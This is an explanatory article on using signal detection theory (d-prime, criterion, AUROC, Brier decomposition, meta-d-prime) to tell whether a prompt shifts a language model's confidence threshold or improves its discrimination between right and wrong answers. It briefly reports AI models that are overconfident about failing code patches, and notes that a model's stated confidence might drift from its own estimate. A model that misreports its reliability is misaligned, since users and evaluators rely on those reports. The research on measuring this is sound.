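# Threshold Shifts and Real Discrimination in Language Models' Confidence Reports

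## What can a prompt change in a model's confidence report?

When prompted, a language model can state how sure it is of an answer, either as a percentage or in a phrase such as "fairly confident". Users rely on these statements to decide which answers to check, and evaluators use them to test whether a model is candid about its own reliability. But the statements change with the wording of the prompt. A new instruction may change only how readily the model reports high confidence, or it may change how well its reports separate right answers from wrong ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, provides separate measures of these two effects.

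In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs that usually span several files. Separate agents running on the same models then reviewed the patches, with access to the code but not to test results, and estimated the probability that each patch was correct. With an ordinary review prompt, 72% of the estimates for failing patches were 0.7 or higher. When the prompt told reviewers that their job was to find problems, that share fell to 45%.

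The fall from 72% to 45% leaves out the patches that worked, so it doesn't show whether the reviewers became better at recognising bad patches or gave lower numbers to every patch. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared failing patches with working ones. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 0.12 on failing patches and 0.11 on working ones, which is almost entirely a general lowering. Gemini lowered its estimates by 0.18 on failing patches and 0.05 on working ones, and Claude by 0.16 and 0.08. These two models seem to have become better at telling the groups apart, although neither difference was statistically significant in so small a sample. The bug-hunting reviewers also took about 23 steps per patch instead of 13, so any gain may come from extra inspection of the code rather than franker reporting of what the model would have found anyway.

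### Two ways to read a model's confidence

The reviewers' estimates are an example of verbalized confidence, a number or phrase the model gives for how likely its answer is to be right. A prompt can ask for the answer and the number together, or a later prompt can show the model its answer and ask for the probability that it is true.

A prompt can easily change the confidence a model reports. In *SteerConf*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025) added to a standard question an instruction to be very cautious and to give low confidence on almost all answers. The average confidence of GPT-3.5, now a very old model, fell by about 15 to 26 percentage points across seven test sets. A milder instruction, which only warned against giving a wrong answer with high confidence, lowered the average by less than two points. A model can follow the stronger instruction without any information about which of its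 answers are wrong.

Rewording a question about confidence can change the model's report even when the prompt doesn't ask for caution. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) took DeepSeek Flash's and Claude Sonnet 5's answers to 99 trivia questions, held those answers fixed, and asked for confidence again in equivalent terms. One variant asked how likely the answer was to be wrong, and the researchers subtracted the reply from one. Changing only the question moved the reported confidence across a cut-off of 0.8 for between 4% and 9% of the answers.

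Work on these reports goes back to 2022. According to Meyer and colleagues, Kadavath and colleagues found that models could sometimes evaluate their own answers, and Lin, Hilton and Evans taught a model to express calibrated uncertainty in words. Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 that, for models tuned to follow instructions, directly stated confidence could outperform confidence derived from the model's probabilities. Xiong and colleagues soon found that models were systematically overconfident and that prompts had large effects. The models in those studies are several generations old, so their scores can't be used to judge current models.

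Researchers can compute token-probability confidence without asking the model how confident it is. A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Researchers can combine the probabilities of the answer's tokens, usually with a correction for length because each additional token makes the product smaller. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, averages the logarithms of the token probabilities for this reason. The resulting score is finely graded, whereas verbalized confidence tends to come in round numbers. However, some commercial services do not disclose the probabilities needed to compute it.

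Verbalized confidence and confidence from token probabilities can disagree about the same answers. A common way to compare them is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), verbalized confidence scored between 0.53 and 0.60, and confidence from token probabilities between 0.63 and 0.75. Meyer and colleagues obtained 0.956 and 0.937 from verbalized confidence on their trivia questions, though with only eight or nine errors per model. Verbalized confidence can evidently be nearly worthless or very good, depending on the model and the task, and a result about one measure does not carry over to the other.

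### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence reports can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers at that level that are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Cacioli illustrates the difference with two imaginary models.

Model A reports 90% confidence on every question and is right 90% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help a user decide which answers to check, because the wrong answers have the same reported confidence as the right ones.

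Model B is right 80% of the time, and it reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its calibration is poor, since none of the answers marked 60% is right, but a user who checks just those answers will catch every error. Expected calibration error, the usual summary of calibration, averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over all answers. It is zero for model A and 16 percentage points for model B, so ranking by this score puts model A first even though its confidence reports are less informative.

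Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, describe a more extreme case, a respondent who gives 100% to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. This respondent discriminates perfectly, but anyone who takes the 99% at face value is badly misled. Such cases lend some support to the view of Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, that calibration is the more useful property once a model is in use. They count it as a limitation that AUROC stays the same when a model inflates all its confidences by the same amount. That may well be a limitation for someone choosing a product, but it is an advantage for someone studying prompts, because a measure unaffected by a general raising or lowering of the numbers can show whether anything else has changed.

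A researcher who knows the outcomes for a sample of answers can repair calibration by relabelling the numbers, for instance by reading every "90%" as "40%". Kaddour and colleagues fitted a curve that converted GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates under the ordinary review prompt into probabilities that better matched the outcomes. This reduced the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 under the bug-finding prompt. But relabelling cannot separate model A's right answers from its wrong ones, because they all carry the same number.

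### Evidence and threshold

Signal detection theory grew out of radar research, where an operator has to decide whether a faint mark on a screen is an aircraft or noise. In 1954 Wilson Tanner and John Swets applied it to human vision. It suited psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to sensation, because a person who reported many faint lights in a traditional experiment might have had sharp eyes or just been inclined to say "yes". David Green and Swets criticized traditional experiments for this ambiguity in their 1966 textbook on the theory.

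The theory assumes that each trial gives the observer some amount of evidence, which we can picture as a point on a line. Trials with a real signal tend to fall further right than trials with noise alone, but the two distributions overlap, so some noise trials fall further right than some signal trials. The observer sets a threshold and says "yes" to any trial beyond it. A "yes" to a real signal is a hit, and a "yes" to noise is a false alarm.

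Either the threshold or the separation between the two distributions can change. A sentry in wartime may lower the threshold and challenge every rustle in the bushes. The sentry will then catch more intruders but also stop more foxes, so hits and false alarms rise together. The sentry's hearing is no better than before. Better hearing would move the two distributions further apart, and the sentry could then catch more intruders while stopping fewer foxes. Psychologists call the separation "sensitivity" and the threshold the "criterion". When the evidence concerns whether an answer is right, sensitivity is the same as discrimination.

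Two language models can also discriminate about equally well but have different thresholds. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines results on When2Call, a benchmark that tests whether a model calls an external tool when it should and refrains when it should not. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. But Gemma rarely called the tool, even when a call was needed, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. These are decisions to act, not confidence reports, but an accuracy score hides the difference in thresholds just as the 72% and 45% do.

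### Judging the question and judging the answer

Applying the theory to confidence takes one more step because a model that answers a question and rates its answer makes two judgments. The type-1 judgment is the answer itself, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative in one of Servajean and Servajean's tasks. The type-2 judgment is whether that answer is right.

At type 2, the "signal" is whether the answer is correct. *Metacognitive sensitivity and symptoms of mental disorder*, a review of research on people, defines high confidence in a right answer as a type-2 hit, whichever answer it was, and high confidence in a wrong answer as a type-2 false alarm. The type-2 hit rate is the share of right answers that receive high confidence, and the type-2 false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers that do. The drop from 72% to 45% in the coding study was in the false-alarm rate and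 leaves out the hit rate.

When a model reports its confidence as a percentage, the researcher has to choose a threshold for high confidence. If the threshold is 70%, a prompt that lowers every number has the same effect as raising the threshold, because an answer then needs stronger evidence to reach 70%.

Real distributions can overlap almost completely. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined the hedges that models add without being asked about their confidence. Models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. If an answer without a hedge counts as a high-confidence report, the hit rate is 88.9% and the false-alarm rate is 75.3%. The hedges carry some information, but the AUROC was only 0.56.

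Comparing the correlation between confidence and accuracy under each prompt would be simpler, but a shift in the threshold could change the correlation and be mistaken for a change in self-knowledge. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warned that response biases can distort correlation coefficients in research on people. Measures built on hit and false-alarm rates are designed to avoid this problem, though they have difficulties of their own.

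None of this assumes that a model introspects. Cacioli defines monitoring by how well an internal signal separates right answers from wrong ones, which doesn't require a second system to monitor the first, and compares this to how researchers study animals. This caution is warranted because a confidence report may not measure correctness at all. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that verbalized confidence was a much better predictor of whether a model would later stand by its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right. "Evidence" and "threshold" describe a pattern in the reports that can be measured whatever produces it.

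### The possible outcomes

Changing the prompt can change the threshold, discrimination, both, or neither. The table shows the typical pattern when the threshold rises or discrimination improves.

| What the prompt changed | High confidence on right answers | High confidence on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold only | Less often | Less often |
| Discrimination only | More often | Less often |
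| Both | Depends on the size of each change | Less often |
| Neither | About as often | About as often |

High confidence on wrong answers becomes rarer in three of the four rows, so a fall in confident errors is not enough by itself to tell which row applies. In the coding study, GPT-5.2-Codex fits the first row because its AUROC went from 0.58 to 0.55, a change well within the margin of error. Gemini (0.51 to 0.57) and Claude (0.55 to 0.64) may fit the third row, but the evidence is weak.

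Both changes can also go in the opposite direction. Claude Sonnet 5 had an AUROC of 0.959 under the original question of Meyer and colleagues, but 0.927 and 0.909 under the two equivalent questions. The sample contained eight errors, so this difference may be due to chance. A prompt classed as "neither" can still change the output, because some answers can gain confidence and others lose it while both rates stay the same.

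A prompt may change the answers as well as the confidence reports, which makes comparison harder. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-OSS-20B arithmetic problems under prompts that praised either caution or competence. The model gave four confident wrong answers when caution was praised and eight when competence was. But at the higher of two reasoning settings, accuracy was also better under caution, 79% against 67%, with 24 runs in each condition. Some of the confident errors may therefore have disappeared because the model got those problems right. The coding study avoids this difficulty because both prompts dealt with the same finished patches.

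Someone evaluating a model's honesty needs to know whether a prompt shifted the model's threshold for reporting confidence or improved its discrimination between right and wrong answers. A prompt that only raises the threshold makes the model sound more modest, but its reports are no more useful for telling which answers are wrong. If discrimination improves, the reports contain information they lacked before, and the evaluator has to ask whether the model had that information all along.

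## How do d-prime and the ROC curve separate a moved threshold from better discrimination?

Suppose a model has answered 1,000 questions, 700 of them correctly. An evaluator asks it to label each answer "high confidence" or "low confidence", then repeats the request for the same answers with two other prompts, A and B, that ask for caution. The first prompt is the baseline. The hypothetical results are as follows.

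| Prompt | Right answers with high confidence | Wrong answers with high confidence | Accuracy among high-confidence answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 483 of 700 (69%) | 93 of 300 (31%) | 84% |
| A | 350 of 700 (50%) | 48 of 300 (16%) | 88% |
| B | 350 of 700 (50%) | 15 of 300 (5%) | 96% |

High-confidence answers are right more often under both cautious prompts, but prompt A only raised the threshold, while prompt B also improved discrimination. Their accuracy doesn't distinguish the two effects, because a stricter threshold alone could produce any of these accuracy figures. With baseline discrimination, the model could reach 96% by giving high confidence to about 54 right answers and two wrong ones. Under prompt B, it reaches 96% while giving high confidence to 350 right answers.

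### Calculating d-prime and the criterion

In the simplest version of signal detection theory, the evidence for right answers and the evidence for wrong ones follow normal distributions (bell curves) with the same standard deviation. The hit rate H is the share of the right-answer curve above the model's threshold, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of the wrong-answer curve above it.

The function z turns these shares back into distances. For a share p, z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean, that has a share p of the curve below it. Half the curve lies below the mean, so z(0.50) is 0, while z(0.69) is about 0.5 and z(0.16) is about −1. The standard formulas, as given by Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, are:

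d-prime = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

The subtraction in the first formula cancels the threshold. If the wrong-answer curve has its mean at 0, the right-answer curve has its mean at d-prime, and the threshold is at t, then z(F) is −t and z(H) is d-prime − t. Their difference is d-prime wherever the threshold lies. The formula for c gives t − d-prime/2, the distance from the midpoint between the two means to the threshold, so c is positive when the threshold lies above the midpoint.

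| Prompt | z(H) | z(F) | d-prime | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1.0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | −0.99 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | −1.64 | 1.64 | 0.82 |

Prompt A leaves d-prime at 1.0 and moves c by half a standard deviation, so its effect is a pure threshold shift. Prompt B raises both d-prime and c. Its c is higher than A's even though the two prompts have the same hit rate, because c is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the two curves, and that midpoint moves when the curves move apart. A difference in c is therefore easiest to interpret when d-prime is the same in both conditions.

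Verbal instructions can affect people in a similar way to prompt A. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) cites research in which the definition of reasonable doubt affected jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones.

Some simpler measures confound discrimination with the threshold, and Stanislaw and Todorov list two of them. One is H − F, which falls from 0.38 to 0.34 under prompt A although discrimination hasn't changed. The other is the share of correct verdicts when "high confidence" counts as a verdict of "right" and "low confidence" as a verdict of "wrong". That share is 69% at baseline, 60% under A and 64% under B, so the model appears worse at judging its answers even under B, the prompt that improved discrimination.

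The z function is infinite when a rate is 0 or 1. A common correction adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the counts of right and wrong answers, before calculating the rates. When a model makes few errors, a single answer can still change d-prime a lot. Claude Sonnet 5 made only eight errors on the trivia questions of Meyer and colleagues, so its corrected false-alarm rate would be 0.056 with no confident errors and 0.167 with one. That changes d-prime by 0.63, nearly the whole difference between prompts A and B.

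### What the ROC curve adds

An ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. A very high threshold, which gives almost nothing high confidence, produces a point near the bottom left, and a very low one produces a point near the top right. When d-prime is 1.0, the curve passes through the baseline point (F = 0.31, H = 0.69) and prompt A's point (0.16, 0.50). At a false-alarm rate of 0.05, the hit rate on this curve is only 0.26, but prompt B's was 0.50. Prompt B's point is therefore well above the curve, and moving the threshold could not have produced it.

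The area under the curve, AUROC, summarizes discrimination across all thresholds. With equal variances it follows from d-prime:

AUROC = Φ(d-prime/√2)

Here Φ is the inverse of z and turns a distance back into a share. The √2 comes from comparing a right answer and a wrong answer, each drawn at random. The difference in their evidence has a mean of d-prime and a standard deviation of √2, and the right answer ranks higher whenever that difference is positive. AUROC is 0.76 for both the baseline and prompt A, and 0.88 for prompt B.

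Maniscalco and Lau point out that any measure of performance implies an ROC curve, made up of all the pairs of hit and false-alarm rates that the measure scores as equal discrimination. H − F implies straight lines, whereas d-prime implies bowed curves that run from the bottom left to the top right. A measure is free of bias only if its implied curve matches the one that real observers trace when their thresholds move. The equal-variance curves implied by d-prime fit human data well in many tasks, but this is an empirical finding that may not hold for a language model.

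Researchers can trace the ROC curve without writing a separate prompt for every threshold. If the model rates its confidence on a scale, each boundary between neighbouring ratings can serve as a threshold, so six possible ratings give five points on the curve. A model that reports percentages can give many more points.

A scale with only two labels gives one ROC point between the corners, and drawing straight lines through it underestimates the area. In the worked example, this method gives an AUROC of 0.69 at baseline and 0.67 under prompt A. Both are below the true value of 0.76, and the difference between them looks like a small loss of discrimination, although discrimination did not change. Stanislaw and Todorov describe the usual remedy, which is to fit a smooth curve, assuming the evidence follows normal distributions.

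### Why relabelling confidence leaves AUROC unchanged

A prompt that lowers every confidence percentage by the same amount acts like a higher threshold. AUROC stays the same because it depends only on the order of the answers from least to most confident, which the prompt doesn't change.

*proxymate* (2026), a paper on correcting proxy estimates, gives a short proof. Let S1 be the confidence in a random right answer and S0 the confidence in a random wrong answer. Let h be any strictly increasing function, so that a higher confidence always maps to a higher number. Then S1 is greater than S0 exactly when h(S1) is greater than h(S0), so the recoding can't change the chance that the right answer has the higher confidence. A recoding that merges different confidences isn't strictly increasing, and the ties it creates can change AUROC.

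Even a drastic recoding of confidence can leave the ROC curve unchanged. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the example of dividing a forecast probability by four and adding 3/8, which squeezes the range from 0 to 1 into 0.375 to 0.625. A model whose confidence changed this way would sound unsure about everything, but its ROC curve would be the same as before. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) found that overconfident and underconfident versions of a simulated forecast had the same AUROC as the ideal forecast, while a version with jitter scored lower. So if a prompt makes a model's confidence reports more erratic, AUROC will fall.

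Average confidence can mislead because recoding confidence reports can change it without changing how the answers rank. Suppose that in the worked example "high confidence" means 90% and "low confidence" means 60%, and that a prompt leads the model to report the square of its former confidence. The 90% becomes 81% and the 60% becomes 36%. Every answer keeps its rank, so AUROC stays the same. But average confidence falls by 14 points on right answers and 19 points on wrong ones, which makes the model look better at recognising its errors. The drop is larger for wrong answers only because a larger share of them started at 60%, where squaring removes 24 points instead of 9.

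The same caution applies to the bug-finding prompt in the study by Kaddour and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.5 lowered its estimates more on failing patches than on working ones, but a recoding could in principle have produced that difference. The rise in its AUROC is better evidence of improved discrimination, though still weak.

*Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) describes AUROC as a measure of potential predictive ability because it ignores the values of the confidence scores.

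### Calibration scores and the Brier score

The Brier score does take the values into account. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

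To calculate them, group the answers by stated confidence. Let w be the share of all answers in a group, P the confidence stated there, f the fraction of the group that is right, and a the overall accuracy. Then:

- reliability is the sum of w × (f − P)² over the groups;
- resolution is the sum of w × (f − a)² over the groups;
- uncertainty is a × (1 − a).

Reliability measures miscalibration, so despite its name a lower value is better. Resolution is high when accuracy differs a lot between confidence levels. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, explains both terms more intuitively. Reliability is how much the Brier score would improve if each stated confidence were replaced with the accuracy observed at that level. Resolution is how much better these corrected confidences would score than a forecast that always gave the overall accuracy.

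The stated confidence P appears only in the formula for reliability, so relabelling can't affect resolution as long as different values stay different. With labels of 90% and 60%, the baseline reports have a reliability of 0.005, a resolution of 0.026 and a Brier score of 0.189. Subtracting 20 points from every report raises reliability to 0.016 and the Brier score to 0.200 but leaves resolution at 0.026.

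Resolution is not a full substitute for AUROC. If the model swapped its two labels, saying 60% where it had said 90% and vice versa, resolution would stay the same even though higher confidence would now go with lower accuracy. Resolution can also change when a threshold moves, because with only two labels a new threshold regroups the answers. Prompt A lowers resolution from 0.026 to 0.021 without any loss of discrimination, while prompt B raises it to 0.039. A similar problem occurs on finer scales, because researchers often sort percentages into bins before they calculate the three parts, and a recoding can move answers between bins and change the estimate.

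Expected calibration error averages the gap between f and P without squaring it, and has no term for resolution. In the worked example, it is 7 percentage points at baseline, 2 under prompt A and 5 under prompt B. An evaluator who relied on it would prefer prompt A, even though only prompt B made the model better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Prompt B scores worse because answers marked 90% are right 96% of the time and those marked 60% are right 55% of the time, a mismatch that relabelling can fix.

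Calibration and resolution can also rank real confidence measures in opposite orders. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared verbalized confidence with the agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question. It used small Qwen2.5 models, which are now well behind the best, and converted their verbalized confidence from five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", into probabilities. On 842 questions, verbalized confidence had a lower calibration error than agreement (0.037 against 0.070) but half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064). The models answered 28% of these questions correctly, and the converted confidence mostly stayed near that figure, which kept the calibration error low but did little to identify the right answers.

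Training can also improve calibration without improving discrimination. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for accurate verbalized confidence. Calibration error fell, but AUROC did not rise. The model had learned to choose among a few high numbers so that its confidence better matched its average accuracy, but it had not learned which of its answers were wrong. A new prompt could lower calibration error in the same way.

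### When one pair of rates is not enough

The d-prime formula assumes that the evidence varies equally for right and wrong answers. If it doesn't, d-prime can change even when only the threshold has moved.

Suppose evidence for wrong answers has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while evidence for right answers has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The wider spread is plausible because some right answers may have very strong evidence and others may be lucky guesses. With the threshold at 0.5, the hit rate is 0.63 and the false-alarm rate is 0.31, so d-prime is 0.83. Moving the threshold to 1.0 lowers the rates to 0.50 and 0.16 and raises d-prime to 1.0, even though the distributions haven't changed and both points lie on the same ROC curve.

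The rates at the higher threshold are the same as prompt A's. If the baseline hit rate had been 63% instead of 69%, prompt A's result could have come from a pure threshold shift on this unequal-variance curve, yet the simple d-prime would have been higher under prompt A than at baseline. One pair of rates per prompt isn't enough to tell which account is right. Stanislaw and Todorov note that the equal-variance assumption can be tested with ratings on a scale but not with yes/no data.

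To test it, a researcher plots z(H) against z(F) for several thresholds. If both distributions are normal, the points of this z-ROC plot fall on a straight line, and its slope s is the standard deviation for wrong answers divided by the standard deviation for right ones. A slope of 1 means equal variances. In the example the slope is 1/1.5, or 0.67. The measure d_a uses the slope to correct d-prime:

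d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

The measure d_a is the distance between the two means divided by the root mean square of the two standard deviations. In the example, d_a is 0.78 and the area under the curve, Φ(d_a/√2), is 0.71 at both thresholds. When the slope is 1, d_a equals d-prime.

Unequal variances are a familiar problem in research on people. In *Stop using d′ and start using da*, Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein urge memory researchers to change measures. *Don't use d′ for visual detection* makes the same case for experiments in which people look for a target, because the evidence tends to vary more when the target is present.

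Language models can depart from equal variance further than human recognition memory, which typically gives a slope of about 0.8. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) analysed the token-probability confidence of three small models from 2023 and 2024 on factual questions. The slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, dataset and temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words). On trivia questions at a temperature of 1, it was 0.63 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 0.57 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 0.78 for a Llama model without instruction training.

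When the slope is below 1, raising the threshold also raises the simple d-prime. With a slope of 0.57, raising the threshold by one standard deviation of the wrong-answer evidence adds 0.43 to d-prime. A prompt that only made such a model more cautious would therefore seem to have improved its discrimination. Verbalized confidence may not have the same asymmetry, but Cacioli's slopes are a good reason to check for it before comparing prompts by d-prime.

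A weakness of d_a is that it relies on a fitted curve. On the trivia questions, Cacioli estimated a d_a of 1.97 for Mistral and 1.39 for Llama-3-Instruct, and concluded that Mistral discriminated better even though its calibration error was slightly higher. But Mistral had the lower AUROC, at 0.71 against Llama's 0.77. If the evidence followed normal distributions, a d_a of 1.97 would imply an AUROC of about 0.92. Cacioli warns that the Mistral estimates were sensitive to how the confidence scores were grouped, and a different grouping gave values between 1.45 and 1.59. When d_a and AUROC disagree this much, AUROC is the safer measure, because it doesn't assume the distributions have a particular shape.

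A given slope can also have more than one cause. Maniscalco and Lau simulated an observer with equal variances whose confidence was more informative for one type of answer than for the other, and the results could look like those of an observer with unequal variances. This ambiguity applies to curves that combine answers with confidence ratings. For judgments of an answer's correctness, the assumption of normal distributions is doubtful anyway. That is one reason to consider meta-d-prime, which the next section explains.

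The same experiment shows how to test for a pure threshold shift. Cacioli predicted that temperature would move the criterion, c, but not AUROC, and used simulations to decide in advance that an AUROC change of up to 0.016 would count as no change. Such a limit is necessary because a small study can miss a real difference. AUROC rose by 0.071 to 0.146 from the lowest temperature to the highest, and c also moved, so raising the temperature did not produce a pure threshold shift. It also changed the answers, and accuracy fell, so the higher AUROC doesn't mean that the models' knowledge improved.

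### Shifted evidence looks the same as a shifted threshold

Even a perfectly measured ROC curve can't distinguish a higher threshold from a uniform drop in the evidence. Prompt A might have raised the model's threshold from 0.5 to 1.0. Or it might have left the threshold at 0.5 and lowered the evidence for every answer by 0.5, as if the model now assigned every answer a lower probability of being right. In both cases the hit rate is 0.50 and the false-alarm rate is 0.16.

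If a prompt adds a constant k to all the evidence, the effect is mathematically the same as lowering the confidence threshold t by k. An answer with evidence x receives high confidence when x + k exceeds t, which is exactly when x exceeds t − k. Finer ratings can't distinguish the two cases either, because adding k to the evidence is the same as lowering every threshold on the scale by k. The criterion c measures where the threshold lies relative to the two distributions, so it can't show whether the threshold or the distributions moved.

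Psychologists have often overlooked that a shift in c can come from a change in perception as well as from a change in the decision rule. *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* (Witt, Taylor and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer or shorter depending on whether the tails at its ends point outwards or inwards. Simulated observers judged whether a line was long (7 cm) or short (5 cm). The tails changed the perceived length by 13%, and the observers always called a line long if it seemed longer than 6 cm. This purely perceptual effect appeared in c and not in d-prime. A second simulation changed the observers' decision rule instead, and the values of d-prime and c were similar to those in the first.

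When two objects on a screen move towards each other and meet, people more often report that they bounced if a sound plays at that moment. An earlier study found that the sound changed c but not d-prime, and the researchers concluded that it affected people's decisions and not what they saw. Witt and colleagues objected that a change in perception would have produced the same result. They partly blame descriptions of c in textbooks and tutorials, including Stanislaw and Todorov's phrase "a bias toward responding yes", which readers can easily take to mean a strategy.

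They allow one exception, for experiments in which some trials contain no stimulus. A perceptual bias can then affect only the trials with a stimulus, which moves the two distributions relative to each other and changes d-prime. A change in c alone therefore does point to the decision. This exception is unlikely to help with confidence reports. The model produces even its wrong answers from some evidence, so they aren't equivalent to trials without a stimulus, and a prompt that makes the model doubt its answers can lower the evidence for wrong and right answers alike.

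For a language model, a pure threshold shift can mean either that the prompt changed the model's estimate of its own accuracy or that it changed only how the model reported that estimate. An evaluator of honesty would judge these cases differently, since only in the second could the report have moved away from the model's estimate. Witt and colleagues recommend looking for evidence beyond the judgments, such as indirect measures, actions and brain imaging. The nearest equivalents for a model are its later choices, such as whether it keeps an answer when it could abstain, and the internal activity from which researchers try to read its confidence directly.

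## Which type-2 measure suits a language model's answers?

The normal distributions assumed for prompts A and B can't be exactly right if a model's confidence comes from the same evidence as its answer. Fleming and Lau summarize a 2003 result by Susan Galvin and colleagues that if the evidence behind the answers follows normal curves with equal variances, the evidence behind the type-2 judgments is far from normal and has unequal variances. The d-prime of confidence reports, or type-2 d-prime, therefore changes with the reporting threshold.

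### How the threshold changes a type-2 d-prime

For example, a model might judge whether sentences are positive or negative. Its evidence has a mean of 0.5 for positive sentences and −0.5 for negative ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both, so the type-1 d-prime is 1. The model answers "positive" when the evidence is above 0, and its confidence is the evidence's distance from 0. In the theory, this model is an ideal observer because no observer could make better use of the evidence.

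Suppose the model reports high confidence when the evidence lies more than 0.5 from zero. Of the positive sentences, 69% produce evidence above 0 and 50% produce evidence above 0.5, so 72% of the correct "positive" answers get high confidence. Of the negative sentences, 31% produce evidence above 0 and 16% produce evidence above 0.5, so 51% of the mistaken "positive" answers get high confidence. By symmetry, the same percentages apply to the "negative" answers. The table gives the corresponding percentages for two higher thresholds.

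| Confidence threshold | Right answers with high confidence | Wrong answers with high confidence | Type-2 d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72% | 51% | 0.56 |
| 1.0 | 45% | 22% | 0.65 |
| 1.5 | 23% | 7% | 0.71 |

The observer's evidence is the same in every row, and all three points lie on one ROC curve with an area of 0.66. Yet a prompt that moved the threshold from 0.5 to 1.5 would raise the type-2 d-prime by more than a quarter. This happens because neither confidence distribution is a bell curve, so the z function no longer removes the threshold's effect. Confidence in wrong answers is most often close to zero, with higher values progressively rarer, while confidence in right answers peaks at 0.5 and is cut off at zero.

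Researchers still use type-2 d-prime on language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew the answer. They calculated type-2 d-prime from these yes/no reports, treating it as a measure that controls for a general tendency to say yes. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.68 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95.

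The two models had very different thresholds. The published percentages imply that Gemini responded yes for 97% of the questions it got right and 88% of those it got wrong, while Claude responded yes for 84% and 52%. An ideal two-choice observer with a type-1 d-prime of 1.75 would have a type-2 d-prime of 0.70 at Gemini's hit rate and 0.93 at Claude's. A difference in threshold could account for almost the whole gap, so the two scores aren't good evidence that the models differ in how well they discriminate. The calculation can't show that they discriminate equally well, because trivia questions don't have two fixed answers.

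Park and colleagues' main result is better supported. Their fine-tuning raised the type-2 d-prime of Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model, from 0.29 to 1.02. The model also answered "yes" more often after training, which would have lowered an ideal observer's score. AUROC also rose when they calculated it from the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no".

### How meta-d-prime works

AUROC doesn't assume normal distributions, but it depends on how well the model does the task itself. An ideal observer, which makes perfect use of its evidence, has an AUROC of 0.66 at a type-1 d-prime of 1 and 0.80 at a d-prime of 2. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of someone who answers a two-choice question by chance. The right answers are lucky guesses, so even perfect self-knowledge could not distinguish them from the wrong ones.

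Meta-d-prime uses this dependence to put confidence reports on the same scale as answers. It is the type-1 d-prime that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Maniscalco and Lau calculate it as follows.

The analysis begins with the model's answers alone. For the sentiment task, the type-1 hit rate is the share of positive sentences that the model calls positive, and the type-1 false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences that it calls positive. The formulas already described convert these rates into the type-1 d-prime and the type-1 criterion c.

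They then work out what confidence ratings an ideal observer would give. This observer places confidence thresholds on both sides of c. For "positive" answers and a threshold t above c, the type-2 rates are:

type-2 hit rate = [1 − Φ(t − d-prime/2)] / [1 − Φ(c − d-prime/2)]

type-2 false-alarm rate = [1 − Φ(t + d-prime/2)] / [1 − Φ(c + d-prime/2)]

Each numerator is the share of a curve beyond the confidence threshold t, and each denominator is the share beyond the point where the answer becomes "positive". Moving t traces the type-2 ROC curve, so d-prime and c completely determine that curve. Each value of d-prime has its own curve, and the curves don't cross.

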